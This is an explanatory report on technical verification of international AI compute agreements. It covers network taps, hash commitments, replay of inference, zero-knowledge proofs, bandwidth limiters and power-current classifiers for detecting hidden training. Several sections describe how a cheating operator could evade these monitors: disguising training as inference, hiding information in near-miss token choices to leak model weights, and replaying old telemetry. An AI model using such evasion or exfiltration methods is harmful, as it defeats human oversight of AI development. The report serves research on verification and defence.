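This works only if the owner cannot predict which link the switch will choose, and if the verifier can tell a secret piece from a declared one. Cankaya proposes that the owner label every transfer with its job, layer and training step, so that someone could later repeat that step and compare. Baker and colleagues list analysing the traffic as an unsolved research problem. Nobody yet has an established way to prove from recorded traffic between chips that a cluster ran only the work its owner claimed.

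An owner could also make a secret job harder to catch by having its units exchange compressed updates only occasionally, as Covenant-72B's participants did. The links between units would then carry little traffic most of the time, and a sampler that records 0.01 per cent of the traffic could easily miss the short bursts.

Storage traffic is easier to cover in full because it comes in bursts. DeepSeek's file system averages about 3 gigabytes a second, with peaks of around 40. Cankaya estimates that if several units share recording equipment, 3 terabits a second of capacity per unit would be enough to hash everything. The parts cost between $35,000 and $60,000, plus about $40,000 if the storage network has no suitable fibre. These taps could show a server loading an undeclared model even if the links between chips could not be tapped.

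### What stock exchanges already do

Financial regulators have required something similar for years. MiFID II, a European law on financial markets, obliges trading venues to keep accurately timed records, because a difference of microseconds can show whether a trader acted on information before others had it. According to Cankaya's overview, the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices in Frankfurt, made by Arista, to copy, timestamp and store its network traffic.

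Other commercial taps handle up to 400 gigabits a second. One LDA product records traffic on a 100-gigabit-a-second link, timestamps it to within 100 trillionths of a second and has 60 terabytes of storage, which a fully loaded link would fill in 80 minutes. One American supplier has installed passive taps at about 100 telecommunications service providers so that the providers can carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

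These systems show that the speed and timing are achievable, but they are weaker evidence that a tap could be trusted under a treaty. An exchange owns the network it monitors, and traders who dislike the arrangement can go elsewhere. Under a treaty, the inspected party owns the building, supplies the electricity and employs the technicians, and it may have a national intelligence service looking for ways around the tap.

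The German company Infodas already makes an FPGA-based network card approved for classified German, EU and NATO networks up to the level of SECRET. The company configures the chip in a secure facility after fabrication, so a saboteur at the chip factory would not know where to put a back door. That reassures Germany and its allies, but a rival government would have no reason to trust the card.

### Links that taps cannot easily reach

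Inside a rack, most fast links are copper, which is cheaper than fibre over distances of a few metres. A passive splitter does not work on copper at these speeds. The signal may lose up to 45 dB on the way, leaving about one part in 30,000 of its power, and only elaborate electronics can reconstruct it.

The note describes two ways to tap copper cables. The switch maker could build a copying function into its chips, or the operator could insert a retimer, a device that cleans up and resends the signal. A retimer adds at least 60 nanoseconds of delay, and today's retimers have no output for a copy. Both options need a manufacturer's help and at least a year of preparation.

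How much this matters depends on the computing limit the rule sets. A current Nvidia rack connects 72 B200s by copper, equal to about 164 H100s on the US regulators' scale. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, one rack would take nearly five years to perform 10^25 operations but about six months to reach 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If the taps are only between 256-GPU units, a unit of H100s could reach 10^24 in under four months without sending gradients past a tap. Cankaya warns that a single planned Nvidia rack with 576 processors could train what now counts as a frontier model.

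Google's data centres have a much larger gap. A single pod can contain more than 9,000 of its TPU chips. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, the pod could perform 10^25 operations in about a month without using the links to other pods. Many connections inside the pod are optical, but they are hard to tap because they send light both ways through the same fibre and pass through optical switches that already use up much of the signal loss the links can tolerate. Verifiers would have to rely on edge and storage taps, or persuade Google to change its network.

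Encryption is less of an obstacle for now. Providers usually decrypt users' messages at their own gateways before they reach the data centre, and Google, Amazon and AMD do not encrypt the links between their AI chips. If an operator encrypts traffic, it normally holds the keys and could give them to inspectors once they are no longer in use.

Nvidia, however, is moving towards trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can hide encryption keys even from the machine's owner. If the chip discarded the keys, nobody could later decrypt a recording of the network traffic. An agreement might have to require the tapped links to stay unencrypted, or allow an active tap to decrypt and re-encrypt the data as it passes.

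Manufacturers would also struggle to supply enough samplers. Cankaya uses an estimate of 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, which would need about 58,600 optical switches, one for each unit of 256. The industry made about 10,000 such switches in 2023, and one forecast expected just over 50,000 a year by 2029, though analysts have since raised their expectations. If the world stock reached 100 million H100-equivalents, as the note projects for 2027, about 390,000 switches would be needed. Cankaya would therefore install edge taps first, add storage taps over the following months or year, and tap the links between chips once suppliers have caught up.

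### Prototypes so far

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports that Ulyssean built prototypes with physical taps in 2025, as did the engineering company Amodo Design in 2026. Amodo is now studying whether passive splitters work at current speeds under realistic conditions, which would settle much of the uncertainty about the light budget. There appear to be no published results from taps in a full-scale AI data centre.

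Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* (2026) describes the project closest to a pilot. The company is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers, with 16 H100s in total, at a government-funded research institute. Over 18 months, the institute will direct an independent team that tries to defeat the equipment, and the results will be public even if the attacks succeed.

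The first version will record measurements of the network traffic, such as whether it exceeds an approved level, but will never copy the contents in full, so it will not test full taps of the kind Cankaya proposes. Lucid cites an Amodo progress review that rates work on making sure taps are correctly installed as "not on track". A splitter on the wrong cable, or a second cable that nobody declared, would defeat the whole system. Lucid counts installation among the hardest parts of going from two servers to 100,000 chips.

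## How can the traffic be checked without exposing secrets?

A full recording of a data centre's traffic would be as useful to a spy as to a verifier, because it could contain customers' messages, training data and the model's weights. A rival government with the weights could run the model itself. But if the prover decided which parts of the recording to hand over, it could leave out anything incriminating.

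Usually, the prover keeps the recording of the traffic and gives the verifier only hashes of it. A hash function turns data of any length into a short number, typically 256 bits long. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from its hash, or to find two sets of data with the same hash. Once the verifier holds the hash, which cryptographers call a commitment, the prover can't substitute a more innocent-looking recording.

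### From capture to verdict

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* follows a single customer request through the whole procedure:

1. **Declaration.** The prover keeps a manifest, a log of which job each stretch of traffic belonged to and which model, software and settings the job used.
2. **Capture.** The tap copies the request and the answer as part of one continuous stream, without interpreting either.
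3. **Hashing and timestamping.** The tap hashes the stream in groups of packets and sends out only the hashes. Both sides receive them and note the time. The tap adds no timestamps of its own, since these could carry hidden information.
4. **Storage.** The prover stores the original data. It also recomputes the hashes, to make sure the tap has sent the verifier nothing else.
5. **Challenge.** Days or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
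6. **Delivery.** The prover feeds that data, with the matching manifest entries, into a verification cluster. This is a small, isolated set of computers inside the prover's own facility.
7. **Replay.** The cluster checks that the data gives the hashes on record. It then runs the declared computation again and compares the results.
8. **Result.** The cluster reports whether the records passed. If they did not, it can name the suspicious hashes without revealing the data.

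The prover has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will check. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheating prover would have to anticipate checks that do not exist yet.

If the prover can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the challenge. A replay that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. Cankaya's overview warns that treating every fault as a violation would quickly destroy an agreement, while excusing every mismatch as a fault would let cheating go unpunished. The parties would need to test the system for typical errors and agree in advance how to investigate mismatches.

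The verification cluster is the most sensitive part of the system, because the verifier's own equipment handles the prover's secrets there. The overview proposes at least three sets of computers from separate supply chains, with one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Every set receives the same data, and a result leaves the room only if they all agree. Even a few leaked bits could matter, so the parties would also limit how many disagreements they tolerate. The cluster might fill only three server racks, which would make strict guarding practical.

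Replaying a large model takes powerful AI chips, which are too complex for either side to check thoroughly. Each side would therefore pair an ordinary AI server with a much simpler device that it trusts. The simple device would give the server the inputs but withhold the prover's declared answer. A sabotaged server could not fake a match because it would not know that answer.

Arms-control researchers have built similar systems for nuclear warheads. A computer analyses radiation measurements that would reveal the warhead's design, and inspectors see only whether the object passed. But they do one fixed calculation, whereas an AI verification cluster would have to run whole models and new screening software.

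### Storing the records and protecting the hashes

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates how much the prover would have to store. In its example, 100,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and each token leaves the building in a wrapper of about 200 bytes:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes a second

That comes to about 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). At €500 for a 28-terabyte disk, the disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. Compressing the data, or storing the tokens without their wrappers, would reduce this a lot.

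If the tap hashed every packet separately, the verifier would need about 200 petabytes of storage a year. Hashing packets in larger groups produces fewer hashes but makes each challenge more work. If a single hash covered a month of traffic, the cluster would have to replay the whole month to check it.

Very small groups could also expose the prover's secrets. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and look up which one was sent. Cankaya and co-authors estimate that one specialised chip could guess ordinary text of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together.

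Hashing at full network speed looks feasible. In bench tests for Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a 32-core server kept up with a 400-gigabit link when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer, but not with the smallest packets. The two fastest functions use a secret key, which makes them awkward for a treaty. The prover can't recompute the hashes without the key, but if it has the key, it may be able to construct two records with the same hash. BLAKE3, which needs no key, kept up only with 9,000-byte packets. The gateway design would use SHA-3, another keyless function, on an FPGA. Its designers calculate that about 13 per cent of a $4,000 chip could hash 410 gigabits a second.

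### A gateway without a jointly trusted chip

Neither side would want the other to build the hashing device, because the verifier's version could leak secrets and the prover's could produce false hashes. Building a chip that both trust is extremely difficult. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can plant a back door by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any circuits, and that even an electron microscope would probably not reveal it.

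In April 2026 Cankaya and four co-authors proposed a gateway that avoids the problem. Each side supplies its own processors and uses passive optical splitters to watch what the other side's processors send. All traffic in and out passes through the gateway, which sits just inside the point where the operator decrypts users' messages.

A component called an active warden first rewrites the packets' headers and evens out their timing, like the active taps described earlier. The warden can't set every header value to zero, because some must be unpredictable to stop outsiders from hijacking connections. If either side supplied these values alone, it could hide messages in them.

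The two sides therefore produce the random numbers together. Each picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. They then reveal both numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 0110 and 1100 give 1010. As long as one side chose randomly, the other cannot steer the result. The devices prepare these numbers in advance so that generating them does not delay packets. Both sides check that the warden uses the right numbers.

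A processor that the verifier trusts then hashes the contents. A splitter gives the prover a copy of the processor's output, and the prover compares the hashes with its own. The hashes then pass through a device belonging to the prover, which sends them on at regular times so that their timing cannot carry a message. Another splitter lets the verifier's processor check that this device has not altered them. The only parts that both sides have to trust are the splitters and other simple optical components.

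As of April 2026, the gateway had been simulated in software, but nobody had demonstrated it in hardware. The simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, while the data centre in the storage example sends out 320 gigabits a second, over 8,000 times as much. Cankaya and co-authors expect a hardware demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months, and several of the parts already exist. For example, researchers at Rice University built an active warden for 100-gigabit links from a programmable network switch. A treaty would probably need a warden with its logic fixed in an FPGA, which is harder to attack, but according to the overview nobody has made one.

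### How many records to check

The gateway hashes everything that crosses the edge, so the verifier samples only when it chooses its challenges. The chips exchange far too much data with each other to hash it all, and the samplers described earlier would record only about 0.01 per cent of it. The chance of capturing at least one undeclared transfer between chips is given by the formula used for chip audits, 1 − (1 − q)^n, where q is now the chance that the sampler records a given transfer and n is the number of undeclared transfers.

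If a sampler records a random 0.01 per cent of transfers, the chance that it records at least one of 50,000 undeclared transfers is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or about 99 per cent. On average, it would record five of them.

A captured transfer exposes a breach only if someone checks it and the check shows that it does not belong to any declared job. If the verifier checks a share c of the recorded transfers, and each check succeeds with probability d, the chance of exposing the breach is

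P = 1 − (1 − q × c × d)^n

The table assumes that checks always succeed (d = 1).

| Undeclared transfers | All recordings checked | 1 in 10 checked | 1 in 100 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The true chance could be much lower if the transfers came in short bursts or the prover could predict when the sampler records.

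For traffic at the edge, the verifier can start from the number of checks it can carry out. By the overview's calculation, 3,000 random checks without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that no more than 0.1 per cent of the records are false. If the share of false records roughly matches the share of hidden work, 0.1 per cent of a data centre with 200,000 H100s is the work of 200 chips. In 100 days, those chips could perform about 7 × 10^23 operations, just below the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

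### Why a replay rarely matches exactly

All this depends on replay giving a clear answer, but AI chips often give slightly different results for the same calculation. The main reason is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010.

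AI chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size (how many customers' requests the server is processing together). The differences are tiny, but sometimes they change which token the model outputs. Every later token depends on that one, so the rest of the answer can change too. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, the same prompt produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs, even though the model always output its top-ranked token.

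*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check outputs despite this noise. Models normally choose tokens partly at random, so the provider and the verifier first agree on a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. The verifier then runs the provider's complete answer through the model in one pass, which is typically three to five times faster than generating it. At each position, the verifier measures how far the provider's token scores below its own top choice. When the provider is honest, over 98 per cent of tokens match exactly, and the gap in score is usually small for the rest.

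The researchers tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Among other things, they tested whether it could detect that a provider had secretly compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter, which a cheat might do to free up capacity for undeclared work. With 300 tokens of output, the method separated compressed from honest models almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A second version also compares small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, and it needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit compression. But the fingerprints alone do not show that the model generated the text, because a cheat could write an answer by other means and compute matching fingerprints afterwards.

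The method was less sensitive when the verifier had to accept several types of chip as honest. In that case, the standard score failed to detect a small increase in output randomness for the largest model, though other ways of combining the scores did better. The verifier also needs the model's weights, so for a secret model the replay would have to happen inside the verification cluster.

### Making the replay exact

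More recent work suggests that much of the noise can be removed. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran ordinary inference software repeatedly on Nvidia chips and got bit-for-bit identical results when the conditions stayed the same, even across different chips of the same model. The exceptions were a few routines in which parallel parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish.

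The prover would therefore have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model between chips and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one number per step. Servers that read new prompts and generate answers in the same step would have to record more.

The verifier can repeat the calculation without using the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. For a model with 4 billion parameters, it correctly predicted all 71 million values compared in one of the more complex parts of the calculation. Checking 3,200 requests a day to a much larger model, one that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, would take at least 30 server processors, including a rough allowance for the extra work of imitation. That many checks would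 have a 96 per cent chance of exposing a prover who misreports one record in a thousand.

Another approach is to use software that gives the same result whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this in 2025 with 1,000 runs that gave identical output. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the lab's first version cut how much text a server could produce by about 61 per cent, and other developers later reduced the loss to about 34 per cent. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for reproducible output could slow every other request in its batch, cutting the server's total output by 56 per cent.

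The slowdown is shrinking. *CoRun* (2026) avoids most of the slow routines by scheduling requests differently, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its reproducible routines add minimal overhead. Reliability is still a problem, though. *Vosti* (2026) tested the reproducible modes of two widely used inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, and found mismatches in both when the servers split up or reused work in different ways.

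Software whose results don't depend on batch size also removes a useful clue. With ordinary software, adding a secret request to a batch often changes the rounding in the other answers, so a replay with the declared batch size will not match them. This check can miss a secret request, because some batch sizes give identical results. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose results do depend on the properties inspectors care about.

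These experiments covered only inference, while many proposed rules concern training. Training uses more routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Reproducible alternatives exist, and DeepSeek uses them in training too, so this obstacle can probably be overcome. But Cankaya's tests do not show that a verifier could replay a large training run exactly.

### What could still leak out

As long as replay is inexact, the verifier has to tolerate small deviations, and a prover could use them to hide information in the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much hidden information would get past its checks. The paper considers a thief who has taken over a company's servers to steal its model. Under a treaty, the owner itself might want to smuggle out a model it had trained in secret. For a 30-billion-parameter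 model, the checks left less than 0.5 per cent of the channel usable, which would slow such a leak more than 200-fold.

That is still a lot of data for a large site. Cankaya and co-authors convert the result to about 0.1 bits per token and apply it to a data centre with 200,000 GPUs:

0.1 bits × 2,000 tokens a second × 200,000 = 40 megabits a second

At about 40 million bits a second, a one-terabyte model (8 × 10^12 bits) could leak out in about 200,000 seconds, which is under three days. That rate is the worst case, in which every chip produces text at full speed and the cheat controls all of the text. But it is hundreds of thousands of times the 100 bits a second that Cankaya hoped strict rules on messages could achieve. Such rules would therefore do little good unless replay also became nearly exact.

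The gateway's designers propose exact replay as the main remedy, but they also suggest letting the gateway make the final choice of each token. The data centre would send it about 50 likely tokens with their scores, and the gateway would add just enough random noise to mask the rounding differences. They estimate that the exchange would add less than 0.02 per cent to the time each token takes. Nobody has shown that the method works without making the answers worse.

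Neither remedy would stop every leak, and the designers consider it futile to aim for zero. The gateway also does not limit what users can hide in their prompts. Detecting secret work that produces only a tiny output would require evidence of what the chips were doing, for example from taps between them.

### Mathematical proofs instead of replay

A zero-knowledge proof would let the prover show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data used. The verifier's computers would then not need access to the model or the customers' messages, and the verification cluster would not be needed. Taps would still have to supply the hashes, because a proof about one computation does not rule out others.

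The difficulty has been the time it takes to produce a proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites an earlier system that took nearly 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Newer systems are much faster. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU, 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself. At that speed, four GPUs could complete over 3,000 proofs a day.

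Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, however. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, which would take about a week at 3,000 proofs a day. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights and works on a 400-billion-parameter model. Solberg reports that it handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100, in pieces of 1,024 tokens, but normally checks only one token of each answer.

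Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers, which removes the rounding problem but changes the model slightly. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model agrees with the original on the most likely next token about 86 per cent of the time. A proof about the whole-number version doesn't apply to a server running the original, so companies would have to switch their services to the whole-number version. The alternative, proving the original arithmetic including its rounding, is still an open problem.

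Proofs of training are less developed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Cankaya's overview therefore treats proofs as a backup plan that would replace the verification cluster if they become good enough.

### Guarding the building

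Taps have to intercept all or almost all communication, as MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) points out. Otherwise, every challenged record could pass the check while the results of secret work left by another route.

Someone therefore has to guard the building for as long as the agreement lasts. The overview calls for constant monitoring of the outer perimeter, the tap cables, everyone who enters, and the equipment they touch. Sensors would detect suspicious radio signals and sounds but send the verifier only an alarm, so they could not be used to spy. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the optical parts, taking some to a laboratory if necessary. Because a bribed inspector could smuggle out secrets that no splitter would detect, the prover could insist on inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds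 and watch one another.

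## Could limits on bandwidth or readings of power do the job instead?

Taps and replay require the prover to record its chips' traffic and keep it safe for months. Two simpler methods ignore the contents of the traffic. One limits how fast groups of chips can exchange data, so that a large training run would take far too long. The other measures the electricity the chips use and checks whether the declared work accounts for it.

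### Why a slow cable hinders training

During training, each group of chips that holds a copy of the model exchanges gradients with the other groups after every step and averages them, which keeps the copies identical. Copies of a finished model don't need to communicate with each other. They mostly receive text from users and send text back.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and the gradients take up two bytes per parameter. Each group then has 2 terabytes to send after every step. Over a link of 1 gigabit a second, this takes

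2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte / 10^9 bits a second = 16,000 seconds

or about 4.4 hours. On a normal network the whole step might take ten seconds. Training needs thousands of steps, one after another, and 10,000 of them would take five years.

Serving a model needs far less bandwidth than training one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a rack of 72 GPUs produces at most about 10,000 tokens a second per GPU, or 1.4 megabytes a second for the whole rack at two bytes per token. Training a model of 671 billion parameters would need roughly 100,000 megabytes a second. Both numbers are rough, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. The operator would have to send bare tokens over the limited link, though, because the 250-byte wrappers that Cankaya assumed when estimating the cost of taps would multiply the traffic by 125.

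Today's networks are built for training. Nvidia's *Network Logical Architecture* describes a rack of 18 trays (thin servers), each with four network adapters that run at 800 gigabits a second. A limit of 1 megabyte a second per tray would be 400,000 times lower than the combined speed of its adapters.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the idea to a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues for a "Fixed Set" of chips, which have fast links to each other but cannot easily join a larger network. Scher and Thiergart give 128 chips as an example. A group of that size could still train a model by itself. If the chips were H100s running at 40 per cent efficiency, it would reach 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about seven and a half months, and 10^25 in about six years. A stricter rule would therefore require smaller groups.

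### Testing the limit on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the method in a project supervised by MIRI's Aaron Scher and published the results in July 2026. They used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, joined by a 100-gigabit link. A small program on each server counted the data going in and out.

| Work | Model | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|---|
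| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 3.7B | 2–3 GB a second |
| Training with an exchange every 500 steps | Llama 3.1 8B | Almost none, then bursts of 0.15–0.2 GB a second |
| Writing text | Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB a second |
| Generating images | Stable Diffusion XL | Up to about 700 KB a second |
| Generating short videos | Wan2.2 | Less than for images |

They settled on two alerts, one at 1 megabyte a second and one at 2 gigabytes in an hour. The second was needed because the program reported only every 15 seconds and could miss short bursts. The alerts picked up every training run, including the one that communicated rarely. A busy image service might also trigger the hourly alert, since 700 kilobytes a second adds up to 2.5 gigabytes in an hour.

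These experiments measured traffic, not how much a hard limit slows training or inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin nevertheless conclude that a limit of 1 megabyte a second would stop the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Their data support this for ordinary training, which moved over 10 terabytes between the servers and would need nearly four months to do so at that limit. But the run in which the servers rarely exchanged data moved only about 100 gigabytes, which would take 28 hours. The limit would therefore only have inconvenienced someone cheating with a model this small.

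The bandwidth limit would also need an exception for loading models, because at 1 megabyte a second a two-terabyte model would take 23 days to arrive. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending new weights to a server the verifier trusts, which would check that the agreement allows them.

The paper also acknowledges other weaknesses. The tests used four chips with slow internal connections, which poorly represent a modern data centre, and left out the many small experiments that occupy much of a real laboratory's hardware. More seriously, the paper calls this version trivially easy to fake, because the monitoring program ran on the prover's own machines, where the prover could make it report anything.

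A treaty would need a limiter that the prover cannot reprogram. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Amodo Design built a prototype in 2026 that limits each tray's bandwidth with data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors. In Nvidia's rack design, each tray has one DPU alongside the four fast adapters, so a limiter on the DPU would achieve nothing unless someone also disconnected or limited the adapters. It would also not limit the connections inside the rack, which join all 72 GPUs into what is effectively one machine. Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components* lists their speed as 1,800 gigabytes a second per GPU.

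Clymer (2026), in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, suggests the even simpler option of replacing the fast cables between racks with slow ones. Inspectors can see which cable is plugged in, and no software update will make it faster, but inspectors would still have to look for a second cable.

### When training looks like inference

The trillion-parameter calculation assumes that the groups exchange complete gradients after every step, but Covenant-72B's participants trained for 30 steps at a time and compressed each update. This compression would make an update with two bytes per parameter about 73 times smaller. The table applies it to the trillion-parameter model and counts only the time one group needs to send its update.

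| Update | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 23 days |
| Compressed as for Covenant-72B | 27 GB | 3.6 minutes | 7.6 hours |

At ten seconds a step, 30 steps take five minutes, so a limit of 1 gigabit a second would barely slow this kind of training. A limit of 1 megabyte a second would make it about 90 times slower. Nobody has published a trillion-parameter run with such heavy compression, and it might not work as well at that size. Still, a limit that only rules out today's standard methods is too loose. The limit would have to be close to the bandwidth that inference needs.

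Even then, developers could exchange updates less often. Clymer cites research in which parts of a model trained separately for about 10,000 H100-hours each before the researchers merged them. A rack equal to 100 H100s would take about four days to do that much work, so an exchange lasting several hours would add little to the training time.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for bandwidth limits. In this kind of training, the model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that scored well. Making the attempts is inference, which can take up most of the computing. Clymer worries that a developer could make the attempts on its declared, bandwidth-limited servers and calculate the adjustments at a small hidden site with perhaps 5 per cent of its chips. He concludes that existing prototypes would probably not slow this kind of training much.

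The scheme's weak point is that the hidden site must keep sending the adjusted model back. Clymer thinks ordinary text services could work with a limit of 100 kilobytes a second per rack, since Google's published volumes imply only about 20 kilobytes of incoming text. At that limit, even a small 3-gigabyte model would take over eight hours to arrive, whereas developers now update the model every few minutes. He expects training to tolerate the delay, but the new model would never finish arriving if verifiers also wiped the servers' memory every few minutes. Clymer thinks states could install bandwidth limiters securely with a year's notice, but says the wipes may be impractical because they would have to erase more than 99.99 per cent of a rack's memory.

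Replay would also make this harder, since answers from an undeclared model should not match the declared one. Clymer feared that the tolerance for rounding errors would let enough of them through. A reader replied that this tolerance applies to individual tokens, so an answer written entirely by the wrong model would stand out. The reply fits the DiFR experiments, in which 300 tokens were enough to detect a compressed model. Clymer has since become more optimistic that stricter checks could be ready at short notice. He guesses that they would delay training for at least a year while developers looked for ways around them, or for less time if AI systems were doing the research.

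Inference can also look like training, because large services spread one model over dozens of GPUs in several servers, which constantly pass intermediate results to each other. In the DeepSeek arrangement that Cankaya used for his estimates, some servers process the prompts and send their working data to others, which generate the answers. A bandwidth limit on every server would cripple such a service. The verifier would have to apply the limit at the boundary of the whole group of servers, and a larger group can train a larger model without sending data across that boundary.

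### Accounting for the electricity

Power meters do not restrict the chips at all. Baker and colleagues propose using them for compute accounting, which compares the work a site could have done with the work it declared:

1. Meters that the verifier trusts record how much electricity the servers use.
2. The verifier estimates how much computing the chips could have done with it.
3. The prover lists its jobs, and the verifier re-runs a random sample to find out how much computing they really need.
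4. The verifier subtracts the declared work from the estimate and investigates any gap.

Power readings work well for chips that are supposed to be idle. In the example of the state that declared 30,000 H100s and said a third were idle, running the idle chips at full load would raise their share of the site's power demand to about 14 MW, which any meter would detect.

Busy chips are harder to account for, because a chip can draw a lot of power while it waits for data, so power use does not translate directly into a number of operations. The prover also has a reason to exaggerate how much computing its declared jobs needed, for example by claiming to run them with deliberately slow software while actually using efficient software. The verifier would then have to work out how efficiently a competent engineer could have done each job. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved research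 problems, along with spotting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s is busy for 100 days. The meters are accurate to 1 per cent, the conversion from electricity to computing to 4 per cent, and the estimate of the declared work to 3 per cent. If these errors are independent, the combined error is

√(1² + 4² + 3²) ≈ 5 per cent

which is the work of about 5,000 chips. These percentages are invented, but they show what a seemingly respectable measurement can miss.

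| Uncertainty | Chips it could hide | Operations they could perform in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 0.3% | 300 | 1.0 × 10^24 |

At 5 per cent, the site could hide a run well above the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act. To enforce the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, the verifier would have to account for 99.7 per cent of the work. Measuring for longer reduces random errors, but it does not correct a conversion factor that is always 4 per cent too low. It also gives hidden chips time to do more work.

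### Recognising training by its current

A meter on the whole site measures only total power, but a sensor on a single chip can pick up phases of a training step that inference lacks. After calculating the gradients, the chip updates the weights, and during this it briefly spends most of its time moving data to and from memory and draws less power.

In June 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board said that verifiers could check, already or in the near future, how computing was divided between training and inference. Scher and Thiergart had been more doubtful, expecting that a state could probably defeat attempts to classify work by its power use unless inspectors had temporary access to the code. Three sets of experiments in 2026 tested the idea.

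Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the readings that Nvidia chips already report about themselves, such as power and temperature. They trained a classifier on more than 1,400 records, covering over 100 hours, and included 59 workloads built to deceive it. It was right about 98 per cent of the time but caught only 43 per cent of cases of the best-disguised training. The operator's own software supplies these readings, so a dishonest operator could also replay old ones.

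An external sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cable of one H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. They tested 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

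Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways and tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the disguises. The fourth mixed small updates into long stretches of real inference, and detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also reduced training speed by between 28 and 69 per cent, which is itself a useful deterrent.

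A verifier can't anticipate every disguise, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded an H200's supply current during the declared work and set an alarm for anything different. The alarm detected all 188 short episodes of training that he had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

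This method depends on the quality of the recording it starts from. If inspectors forget to record one kind of declared work, the alarm may sound constantly, but they can at least see that something is wrong. A prover who secretly trains during the recording does more damage. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that Kimpson used to set the alarm made it miss one kind of hidden training completely, with no false alarms to warn the inspectors. The alarm still recognised undisguised training, so a simple test using that would not have revealed the fault.

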